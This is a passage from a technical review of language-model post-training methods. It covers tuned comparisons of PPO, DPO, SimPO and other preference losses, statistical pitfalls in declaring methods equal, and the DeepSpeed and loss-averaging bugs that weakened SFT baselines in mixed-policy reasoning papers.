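Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, considered the hyperparameter search in *Back to Basics* somewhat limited and ran a much larger comparison of 17 algorithms on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. It took more than 3,500 training runs and over 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. For TL;DR, they trained some models with a learned reward model and others with a rule that combined word overlap with a length penalty. For HH, they used only a learned reward model.

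Each algorithm received the same compute budget and a grid of three settings. Two were common to all: the learning rate (1×10⁻⁷, 1×10⁻⁶ or 1×10⁻⁵) and the weight of the KL penalty (0.05, 0.1 or 0.3). The third was specific to the algorithm, and the team chose it after consulting the people who had developed the methods. Here are the win rates of selected algorithms against the SFT model on 200 prompts, with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model as judge:

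| Algorithm | Third setting in the sweep | TL;DR | HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Responses per prompt: 10, 20, 50 | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | Sampling temperature: 1, 1.5, 2 | 69% | 69% |
| DPO (online) | Extra penalty weight: 0, 0.1, 0.5 | 69% | 69% |
| IPO, a DPO variant | Extra penalty weight: 0, 0.5, 1 | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | Responses per prompt: 2, 4, 8 | 68% | 58% |
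| REINFORCE | Sampling temperature: 1, 1.5, 2 | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | Sampling temperature: 1, 1.5, 2 | 58% | 59% |
| Actor-critic | Whether the value function includes the KL penalty | 56% | 59% |

Spangher and colleagues named IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N as the methods that consistently performed best. That fits the TL;DR results, but on HH, IPO was no better than the SFT model, and best-of-N cloning did about as well as PPO. Only DPO, GRPO and the two forms of REINFORCE clearly outperformed PPO on both tasks.

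PPO's win rate was 11 points lower than DPO's on TL;DR and 10 points lower on HH. Each gap is a little over twice its standard error if the errors in the two win rates are independent, so luck with the prompts is unlikely to explain both. The judge was right only about 70% of the time, which may have made the gaps look smaller than they were. If its mistakes were random, a true win rate of 90% would appear as 66%.

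Actor-critic, which learns a value function as PPO does but has no clip, scored about the same as PPO. This is consistent with the claim in *Back to Basics* that the clip makes little difference.

Two methods in the table differ from what their names may suggest. The DPO here collected new preferences during training, so it is closer to the iterative DPO that Xu and colleagues tested than to the original method, which uses a fixed dataset. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several samples, whereas ordinary best-of-N leaves the model unchanged.

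The equal budgets make this comparison fairer than most, but the PPO grid left out much of what earlier work had found important. It did not vary λ, the batch size, advantage normalisation or how the reference model was updated. PPO has more settings than most of its rivals, so a grid of three leaves more of them untuned. The team acknowledged that focusing on one algorithm might produce better results than their broad survey.

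The stated grid also doesn't fully describe the search. A grid of 27 configurations for 17 algorithms in three setups comes to 1,377 runs, far fewer than 3,500. Several of the winning configurations use a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷, which is not in the grid, so the team must have run trials beyond it. Many other winning configurations, including all three for DPO and two of the three for PPO, used 1×10⁻⁷, the lowest rate in the grid, so an even lower rate might have worked better for them.

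The ranking may not hold for larger models either. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms at four model sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and found that their ranking changed with size. Xu and colleagues saw a related effect on the introductory APPS problems. Their improved PPO was slightly worse than SFT at 7 billion parameters (29.4% against 30.0%) but almost six percentage points better at 34 billion.

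### When is PPO worth the tuning?

A high score after a long hyperparameter search shows how well an algorithm can perform, but someone choosing an algorithm also needs to know what score to expect from the search they have the resources to run. For PPO, these two scores can lead to opposite choices. On APPS, iterative DPO did better than PPO's first configuration but worse than PPO after three changes to that configuration.

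Counting trials understates PPO's disadvantage because each PPO run takes more compute. PPO typically keeps up to four models in memory (the policy, the reference model, the value function and the reward model) and generates responses throughout training. Suppose a PPO run uses four times as much compute as a DPO run, so that a group could run either 20 DPO trials or five PPO trials. If scores vary between configurations with a standard deviation of 2 points for both methods, the calculation in the previous section gives DPO an expected advantage of 1.4 points from its extra trials. PPO's average lead in the experiments by Ivison and colleagues was half that, 0.7 points. The group would therefore probably do better with DPO even if PPO were 0.7 points better whenever both methods had the same number of trials. With four times as much compute, the advantage from extra trials would still be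 about 1.1 points.

Real scores have a ceiling, so with enough tuning, the method with the higher ceiling should eventually win. Good published settings can also save a group much of the search. When Ivison and colleagues reused their hyperparameters on Llama 3, PPO stayed ahead of DPO as long as they kept the original prompts. PPO could be worth considerable tuning on programming problems, where Xu and colleagues found that it beat iterative DPO by 10 points with their largest model. For a general assistant, it may be better to use the same compute to compare preference datasets, or to tune RLOO or GRPO, which use reinforcement learning without training a value function.

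## Do the successors of DPO beat it once all are tuned?

Researchers have proposed more than 20 changes to the DPO loss and usually reported that the new version beat the original. The people who proposed each new loss ran most of these comparisons, and they had more reason to tune their own loss than to tune DPO. The reported gains may therefore overstate how much quality a group gives up by using plain DPO.

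### SimPO and its warning about tuning

SimPO is one of the best-known variants, and its inventors took more trouble over their baselines than most. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced DPO's comparison with a reference model by a(y), the average log-probability per token of a response y. The loss for one preference pair is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,a(y_w)-a(y_l)\,]-\gamma\big)$$

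where γ is the target margin. The loss keeps pushing hard on a pair until β times the preferred response's lead reaches about γ.

They argued for the change on the grounds that a model generates text from its own probabilities, while DPO rewards a response for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model. The response with the higher DPO reward can therefore be the one the model is less likely to generate. After DPO training, the model's implied reward ranked many training pairs correctly, but in almost half of those pairs the rejected response still had the higher average log-probability.

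"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods on four starting models. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned by the team | 15.1% | 21.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
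| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned by the team | 18.2% | 22.0% | 15.9% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 33.8% |

Meng and colleagues tuned every method because they suspected that earlier research had underestimated how much tuning matters and had reported baselines that were too weak. SimPO led DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, but most of the other variants lost their advantage. Of the others, only R-DPO, which adds a length penalty, beat DPO on the length-controlled measure, and by at most 2.3 points.

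The search was still larger for SimPO. Every method had four learning rates. DPO also had three values of β, for 12 configurations in total, while SimPO had two values of β and six of γ, for 48. If the two methods were equally good and each configuration were a random draw, SimPO would win 80% of the time, with an expected lead of about 0.6 standard deviations. With the standard deviation of 2 points assumed earlier, the expected lead would be about 1.2 points, so the number of trials alone doesn't explain leads of 4 to 6 points.

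The range of the search is a bigger concern. The lowest β that Meng and colleagues tried for DPO was 0.01, and later searches on similar models found the best value well below that. Meng and colleagues saw a sign of this themselves when a smaller β improved AlpacaEval 2 results on their fine-tuned Mistral model. For SimPO, they searched only β values of 2.0 and 2.5, but noted that a value as high as 10 worked better in some settings.

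Much of SimPO's lead also depended on its extra hyperparameter, γ. On the fine-tuned Mistral model, setting γ to 0 lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.5% to 16.8%, only 1.7 points above DPO. On Mistral Instruct, the same change lowered the score by 1.2 points. SimPO users therefore have to tune γ as well as β, although a later variant, SimPER, removes both from the loss.

SimPO had no clear advantage on the other tasks Meng and colleagues tested, six standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. For the fine-tuned Mistral model, SimPO averaged 59.3 and DPO 59.2, while KTO, a variant that doesn't need paired responses, averaged 63.4.

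### Eight losses, each with its own search

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a broader test, with a separate search for each of eight losses. They sorted the losses by how each one uses its scores for the preferred and rejected responses, r_w and r_l. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores, and a pointwise loss treats them separately:

$$\ell_{\text{pair}}=\phi(r_w-r_l),\qquad \ell_{\text{point}}=\psi_+(r_w)+\psi_-(r_l)$$

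DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise.

ORPO and ASFT needed changes to make the comparison fair. Both originally combined SFT and preference training in one loss, and neither had a β. The team moved SFT into a separate stage, as in the other methods. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.8% to 24.1% and ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%.

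They then added β to both losses and tuned it, compared with leaving it at 1 and tuning only the learning rate:

| Task | ORPO's gain from tuning β | ASFT's gain from tuning β |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summarisation, win rate | 7.0 points | 43.4 points |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 3.46 points | 8.27 points |

On TL;DR, ASFT reached 87.2% after tuning, so it must have scored about 44% before, compared with 35.6% for the SFT model. Researchers who tested ASFT without β would have called it a failure, even though one missing hyperparameter accounted for most of the deficit. ORPO's gain was smaller but still enough to change a ranking. In the main AlpacaEval 2 comparison, ORPO scored 28.25% with a tuned β, and DPO scored 26.82%. Without the 3.46-point gain, ORPO would have been about two points behind DPO.

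The formula for ASFT suggests why β had such a large effect. With β included, the loss is −log σ(βr_w) − log σ(−βr_l). For z near 0, log σ(z) is approximately z/2 − log 2, so when β is very small the loss becomes

$$2\log 2-\frac{\beta}{2}\,(r_w-r_l)$$

which depends only on the difference between the scores. The best β for ASFT on TL;DR was 0.001, so the tuned version of this pointwise loss behaved almost like a pairwise one.

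The main results on the Llama models appear below. The number of configurations is the number of β values times the number of learning rates in the search at 8 billion parameters. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

| Loss | Type | Configurations (8B) | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Mean of top three, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 11.43% | 26.82% | 26.16% | 19.0% |
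| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 11.24% | 28.18% | 27.07% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 10.56% | 27.65% | 26.99% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 10.67% | 28.25% | 25.67% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 10.36% | 23.15% | 22.52% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 10.33% | 23.21% | 22.51% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 10.62% | 23.19% | 22.75% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 10.63% | 20.82% | 20.26% | 13.5% |

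At 8 billion parameters, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks. The average gap was 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. The pointwise losses had at least as many trials as the pairwise ones, so a larger search can't explain the gap.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also ran a permutation test. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and the test counts how many of those splits give a gap at least as large as the real one. At 8 billion parameters, on each of four measures, only the real split did, so p = 1/70, or about 0.014. This is the smallest p-value the test can produce, and it would have been the same whether the gap was half a point or 20 points. The four results are also not independent, because they come from the same eight trained models.

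Results on other models are more persuasive than the p-value. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The same happened with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths problems, where a program rather than a judge checks the answers. The team also tested two more scoring formulas from other papers, each in a pairwise and a pointwise form. The pairwise form did better in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. These comparisons isolate the effect best, because only the way the scores enter the loss differs.

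With the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap on AlpacaEval 2 was only half a point, and at 7 billion parameters the two groups overlapped on maths. The gap at 8 billion parameters is also somewhat uncertain because of the search ranges. Three of the four pointwise losses did best at the lowest learning rate in the search, 3×10⁻⁷, so an even lower rate might have helped them. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate, 1×10⁻⁶, so a higher rate might have helped them too.

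### Why pairwise losses might do better

The team starts its explanation with the case where all the scores for one prompt rise by the same amount. This doesn't change a pairwise loss, because the differences between the scores stay the same, but it usually changes a pointwise loss, so training with a pointwise loss also moves the overall level of the scores.

Suppose β = 1 and the preferred response scores 3 while the rejected one scores 1, so the pair is already in the right order. DPO's formula gives gradients of −0.12 for the preferred score and +0.12 for the rejected one, which sum to zero. ASFT gives −0.05 and +0.73, so most of its update lowers the rejected score, even though it is already the lower of the two.

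Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses up capacity the model needs for harder pairs. The gap should then appear only at intermediate capacity, because a model too small for the task can't make use of the difference, and one large enough to do the task easily has capacity to spare. They tested this with tiny artificial networks, averaging over 1,000 repeats. When some prompts had higher scores than others for both responses, pairwise losses did clearly better in networks with three hidden units, but not in networks with more than four.

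The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but a network with three hidden units is far simpler than a language model. The explanation is also hard to test on real tasks, because nobody measured difficulty independently. TL;DR counts as easy and UltraFeedback with the 3-billion-parameter model as hard partly because the losses performed similarly in those two settings.

### Did any variant beat DPO?

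Gorbatovski and colleagues write in their introduction that after tuning, "all methods perform similarly or worse than DPO". Their results support this for the pointwise losses but are less clear for the pairwise ones.

At 8 billion parameters, DPO's best score was the lowest of the four pairwise losses on both benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2 it was 1.4 points behind ORPO's, but each score has a standard error of around 0.8 points, so the difference could easily be noise. ORPO's lead also came from one unusually good configuration, and ORPO fell behind DPO when the team averaged each method's best three. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led DPO by 2.5 points, though their 95% intervals overlap, extending almost two points either side of each score. The team tried only seven configurations of SimPO against 18 of DPO, so SimPO's lead can't have come from a larger search. It did benefit from earlier work, since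 its learning rate and its ratio of γ to β came from the SimPO paper.

The Mistral results fit the statement least well. SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score of all eight losses, at 22.3%, while IPO, another pairwise loss, scored 15.9%, a gap well outside the intervals. IPO had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score, so DPO led neither benchmark. SimPO's search on Mistral was wider than DPO's, with eight values of β and an extra sweep over γ, but it ended at β = 2.0 and the recommended ratio of 0.5, which a researcher who ran only the standard settings would also have found.

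On maths, DPO had the highest average of the eight losses on both Qwen models. At 14 billion parameters it scored 32.8%, level with ORPO and 1.3 points ahead of SimPO. SimPO did best with a β of 20, the largest value tried, so a larger one might have closed part of the gap.

SimPO's lead over DPO was smaller in these results than in the SimPO paper, falling from 3.8 points to 0.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 7.5 to 2.5 on Arena-Hard. Both teams fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, and then trained it on UltraFeedback preferences. The later team tried values of β as low as 0.001 for DPO and found 0.003 best, which is lower than any value in the SimPO paper's search. The wider search probably accounts for much of the difference, although the Llama version and the fine-tuning settings also changed.

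### Twenty losses with identical settings

Li took a different approach, giving all the losses the same code, data and learning rate and repeating each run with five seeds. The study covered DPO and 19 alternatives on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and the test was accuracy on the GSM8K test set. These are the results for seven of the 20:

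| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over seeds | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36% | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Hinge | 49.87% | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.945 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.68% | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

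Li concluded that none of the alternatives significantly beat DPO and that SimPO was significantly worse. At 7 billion parameters, however, SimPO came first with 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO.

The evidence for that reversal is weak. Li found that a bug had kept the seed from reaching the component that shuffles the training data, so repeats of a run were identical and the two runs of each method at 7 billion parameters count as only one. On 1,319 test problems, a lead of two percentage points is only about 1.4 standard errors if the errors are independent.

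SimPO's lead at 7 billion parameters also depends on how the program extracts answers. The main results count an answer only if it appears in the required format. Under a more flexible rule that accepts the number elsewhere in the response, DPO scored 85.0% and SimPO 81.0%. SimPO's advantage was therefore in formatting, and SimPO may not have solved more problems than DPO.

The seed bug may also have affected the 1.5-billion-parameter results. An appendix reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training with exactly the same loss value on all five seeds, but the results table shows some spread in accuracy for every loss. The model always picked its most probable next token in these tests, so identical models should have had identical accuracy. The p-values warrant some caution until someone explains the spread.

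### Why identical settings are not equal tuning

Li's hyperparameter table lists a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, with γ = 0.5 for SimPO. The discussion describes these as each method's published defaults, but SimPO's inventors recommended a β between 2.0 and 2.5. Li released the configuration files, so readers can check whether the runs used the table's values or the published defaults.

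If the table is right, SimPO had little chance. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, while SimPO averages them. For a response of 200 tokens, averaging makes the score 200 times smaller, so SimPO needs a β about 200 times as large to have a similar effect. The best values that Gorbatovski and colleagues found follow this pattern:

| Loss | Best β, 8-billion Llama, instructions | Best β, 7-billion Qwen, maths | β in Li's table |
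|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| IPO | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| SimPO | 1.0 | 20 | 0.1 |

On a similar model and task, the shared value was the best one for DPO and 200 times too small for SimPO.

With such a small β, SimPO keeps pushing almost as hard on pairs the model has already learned as on the rest. A pair's weight in the update is σ(γ − βd), where d is the preferred response's lead in average log-probability per token. The weight falls to one half when d = γ/β. With β = 2 and γ = 1, that happens at d = 0.5, when the preferred response's tokens are on average about 1.6 times as probable as the rejected one's. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, it happens at d = 5, when they are about 150 times as probable. Few pairs could get that far without serious damage to the model. SimPO also has no reference model to limit how far training moves the policy.

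The tuned maths results give a better idea of SimPO's real disadvantage. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by Gorbatovski and colleagues scored 78.9% with SimPO and 83.0% with DPO, a gap of about 4 points, compared with 11.5 under the shared settings. The comparison is rough because the models and training data differ, but it suggests that SimPO is somewhat worse than DPO at this kind of problem and that the shared settings greatly exaggerated the difference.

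A test with identical settings is useful because it shows what happens when someone replaces the loss in a working training script and changes nothing else. Li defends the design on those grounds, adding that a separate search for each loss would take too many runs and probably wouldn't change the conclusion. But the search would have been cheap at this scale. The 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours, so trying 15 configurations of each loss would have taken about 90, or $270 at the $3 per GPU-hour that Li assumes. It also isn't safe to assume that tuning would have changed little, since tuning β raised ASFT's score on TL;DR by 43 points.

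### No significant difference does not mean equal

Li made 19 comparisons with DPO. If all the losses were equally good, about one comparison would still have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0026. ORPO's p-value of 0.013 is below the usual threshold but not the corrected one.

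The correction makes a false claim of superiority unlikely, but it makes a real improvement harder to detect. With the spread in these runs, ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected test. The uncorrected 95% interval for its actual lead runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points. The data are therefore compatible with an improvement most researchers would welcome, and they don't show that ORPO and DPO are equal.

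ORPO may lead in this study because it kept its built-in SFT term. Plain SFT on correct solutions did better than DPO at this model size, scoring 54.4% in the corrected runs, close to ORPO's 53.9%. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned a version of ORPO without the SFT term, so the two studies tested different methods under the same name.

IPO also did better than a count of significant results suggests. After fixing the seed bug, Li retrained IPO and DPO with three seeds each. IPO scored between 52.0% and 52.5%, and DPO between 48.2% and 49.6%. IPO's worst run therefore beat DPO's best by more than two points. Three seeds are few, and DPO's settings were untuned too, but the result agrees with IPO's lead in the larger set of runs.

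To show that two methods are practically equal, a researcher has to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that distance of zero. The Hinge loss came closest to DPO, with a difference of 0.11 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −3.3 to +3.5. Narrowing it to one point either side would take more than 40 seeds per method. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but the standard calculation gives about 20%, even before the correction.

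The study by Gorbatovski and colleagues has the opposite gap. They tuned each loss but trained each configuration of their Llama models only once. Most of the compute went to the search. They used about 651 GPU-days in total, and one training run took between 24 and 48 GPU-hours. Retraining the eight winning configurations on one model with four more seeds would have added between 5% and 10% to that total, not counting evaluation.

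## Did reasoning papers measure their gains against faulty baselines?

The studies in this section train models on problems whose answers a program can check (RLVR), so they involve no human feedback. They use the same algorithms as RLHF, mainly GRPO, and face the same difficulty in comparing methods. Their usual baselines are a model after SFT on worked solutions and the model before any training. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that published scores for both had often been too low. Software bugs had weakened some of the SFT models, and poorly chosen test settings had lowered the scores of untrained ones.

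### Two bugs in the SFT baseline

The standard recipe for a reasoning model is SFT on solutions from a stronger model, followed by reinforcement learning. Mixed-policy methods combine the two stages, because reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem the model never solves, while SFT only teaches it to imitate. Five of these methods share a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a training set of about 46,000 maths problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1:

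- LUFFY adds an expert solution to each group of responses that GRPO compares.
- ReLIFT alternates between reinforcement learning and SFT on problems the model fails.
- SRFT applies both losses to every batch.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and lets it write the rest.
- HPT uses SFT when all of the model's attempts at a problem fail, and GRPO otherwise.

The papers that introduced mixed-policy methods reported gains over the standard recipe of SFT followed by RL. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of the apparent advantage to faulty SFT runs in the baselines.

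The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. A batch often doesn't fit in a graphics processor's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimiser, which calculates the update, in the computer's main memory. With that option on, DeepSpeed copied only the first micro-batch's gradients to the optimiser. If a batch of 64 examples was split into four micro-batches of 16, the update ignored 48 of the examples.

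Nothing crashed, and the loss still fell. Adam-type optimisers largely compensate for a smaller gradient, which probably made the problem harder to notice. The bug dated from DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, a September 2024 change meant to correct an earlier error in the same calculation. Someone pointed out the new problem in a comment on that change, according to Limozin's 2026 repair, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*. A later repair, *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, dealt with another case in which the same part of the code silently discarded gradients.

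The other bug concerned how the software averaged the loss. SFT should give every response token in a batch equal weight. OpenRLHF, a training framework built on DeepSpeed, averaged the loss within each small group of examples and then averaged the results. Suppose one group has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The correct average is

$$\frac{100\times2.0+900\times1.0}{1000}=1.1$$

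but the mean of the two means is 1.5. Each token in the short group has nine times as much influence on the update as a token in the long one. In pretraining this shortcut is harmless, because every group contains the same number of tokens. In SFT the lengths nearly always differ.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, training each version with three seeds. They also trained a model with verl, an independent framework that does not use DeepSpeed. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

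| SFT code | Average score | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The optimiser bug accounts for nearly all of the 5.7-point gap. The evidence that the averaging bug lowered scores is weaker, since fixing it added less than a point and there were only three seeds. The repaired code closely matches verl, which is good evidence that no other large error remains.

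The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, so the DeepSpeed bug could affect only the SFT models they were compared with. The Prefix-RFT paper took its SFT baseline from the LUFFY paper. A reader who saw the same weak SFT result in both papers might have thought two groups had confirmed it, but both numbers came from one faulty run.

### The corrected comparison

The next table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge that the training data did not cover. The maths average includes a benchmark missing from the previous table and leaves out MMLU-Pro, so the corrected SFT model's score of 52.2 differs from the earlier one.

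| Method | Origin of the score | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | Limozin and colleagues, three seeds | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of GRPO | Limozin and colleagues, three seeds | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of GRPO | Limozin and colleagues, three seeds | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT | Original paper | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT | Original paper | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT | Original paper | 51.8 | 58.4 |
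| LUFFY | Original paper | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY | Limozin and colleagues, one seed | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT | Limozin and colleagues, one seed | 48.8 | 56.2 |

On maths, SFT alone scored within a point of the best mixed-policy method, and the standard recipe of SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 3.8 points higher than that method. But in the other subjects, SRFT scored 2.6 points higher than the standard recipe.

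The standard recipe's efficiency depends on the number of GRPO steps. The 50-step version needed an estimated 3.6×10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.7×10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8×10¹⁹ for ReLIFT. By the same formula, the 500-step version needs up to 1.4×10²⁰, about twice as many as LUFFY. The 50-step version's score of 55.6 is therefore the fairer one for comparing methods at limited compute, and it still beats every mixed-policy method on maths.

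The gap was much larger on Llama 3.1 8B, a general model with less mathematical training. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, SFT followed by GRPO scored 43.7, compared with 21.5 for HPT, the best mixed-policy method. Three of the five rival methods, including HPT, had used a simpler prompt, but LUFFY and ReLIFT scored 14.4 and 15.6 when Limozin and colleagues ran them with the full prompt. After SFT, the model solved about 60% of its training problems when reinforcement learning began, while LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never exceeded 30%.

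*HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), which is about training medical models, suggests why mixed-policy methods may learn slowly from an expert. GRPO's clipped ratio needs the probability that the expert gave each token. This is usually unknown, so mixed-policy methods set it to 1, and the ratio becomes π, the model's own probability for the expert's token. The gradient is then

$$\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$$

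whereas SFT uses ∇log π. If the model gives an expert token a probability of 1%, the mixed-policy update for it is a hundredth the size of the SFT update. The tokens the model most needs to learn therefore have the least effect. LUFFY reduces this problem by replacing π with π/(π + λ). With λ = 0.1, the same token's update would be about 8% of the SFT update. A model that finds most of the expert's reasoning unfamiliar, as Llama probably did, should suffer most.

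### Bugs, tuning and what remains uncertain

SRFT's advantage also came partly from poor settings for its SFT baseline. The SRFT paper used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 128. When Limozin and colleagues trained an SFT model with those settings, it averaged 48.3 on the benchmarks in the bug comparison. With the settings from the LUFFY and ReLIFT papers (ten times the learning rate, half the batch size and a different schedule), it averaged 53.8. The poor settings had therefore lowered the SFT average by 5.5 points, about as much as both bugs together. SRFT averaged 55.9, so the better settings cut its lead from 7.6 points to 2.1. The original paper had reported 49.7 for SFT, for a lead of 6.2 points.

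Limozin and colleagues adopted the better settings without describing a search of their own, so the SFT baseline could probably be stronger still. The mixed-policy methods could probably be stronger too, since the team kept the original hyperparameters for LUFFY and ReLIFT and trained each model once. Their LUFFY run scored 3.8 points lower on maths than originally reported, and they took the other three methods' scores from the original papers. This matters little for the overall result, because the standard recipe beats even the higher published scores on maths, but it makes the exact margins unreliable.

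The explanation is also better established for some papers than others. LUFFY used the affected software. ReLIFT used a framework with both bugs but did not release its configuration, and HPT gave few details of its SFT stage, so Limozin and colleagues had to assume that the bugs affected both papers. The team also trained models only on maths problems and never applied a mixed-policy method to a properly trained SFT model, a combination they acknowledge might do better than either approach alone.

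### How later papers treated the correction

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey published in October, accepts that bugs produced some of the reported gains. It also says that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning helps only under some conditions, and cites experiments in which SFT made reinforcement learning less effective. In a small medical experiment reported in *HuatuoGPT-3*, SFT followed by reinforcement learning stopped improving once the model had learned to imitate its teacher, although ordinary mixed-policy training also did badly.

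*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a more favourable result for combining SFT and reinforcement learning. At each step, the researchers calculated one update with each method, then averaged the two. When applied to partly pretrained models, this approach beat the standard recipe on pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct. Limozin and colleagues measured the average accuracy of single answers. The two findings don't conflict, because a method that makes a model's answers more varied can improve pass@32 without improving that average.

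A weak SFT baseline reappeared in the same month as the survey. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposed another mixed-policy method and tested it with the same model, data and maths benchmarks. It reported 49.1 for its method, 48.2 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and 44.1 for SFT alone. The corrected figures for the two baselines were 57.0 and 52.2, respectively. *MOER* does not cite the paper by Limozin and colleagues.

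Harder test conditions probably don't explain the difference. Zhong and colleagues also ran LUFFY and ReLIFT, which scored 48.4 and 48.6, close to the 46.3 and 48.8 that Limozin and colleagues measured. Only the baselines with an SFT stage scored eight or nine points lower than in Limozin and colleagues' tests, so the problem was probably in the SFT training. Whether the cause was the same bugs or poor settings, MOER's half-point lead over the best rival is weak evidence that it improves on the standard recipe.

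### Why the test settings are part of the baseline

Even an untrained model's score depends on how researchers test it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much. One of its benchmarks was AIME'24, the 2024 edition of an American school mathematics competition, which has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. On AMC'23, which has 40 questions, one more correct answer raises it by 2.5 points.

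They tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and varied one condition at a time:

| What changed | Largest reported variation in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seed for sampling the answers | 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| The computers that ran the test | 8 points |

Top-p restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, keeping just enough for their probabilities to add up to p. The models had already finished training, so the seeds here affect only their test answers. Differences between computers can come from rounding and low-level software, but part of that 8-point variation is probably luck. If each result was an average of ten runs, results from five identical systems could easily differ by about 4 points on AIME'24.

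Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small. That removes most of the sampling noise, but not the luck of which questions the competition set. DeepSeek's small R1-Distill model, for example, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, and its individual runs had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Averaging ten runs cuts this to 1.5 points. If the 30 questions are a random sample of possible ones, the score of a single run has a total standard deviation of

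$$\sqrt{0.287\times0.713/30}\approx0.083$$

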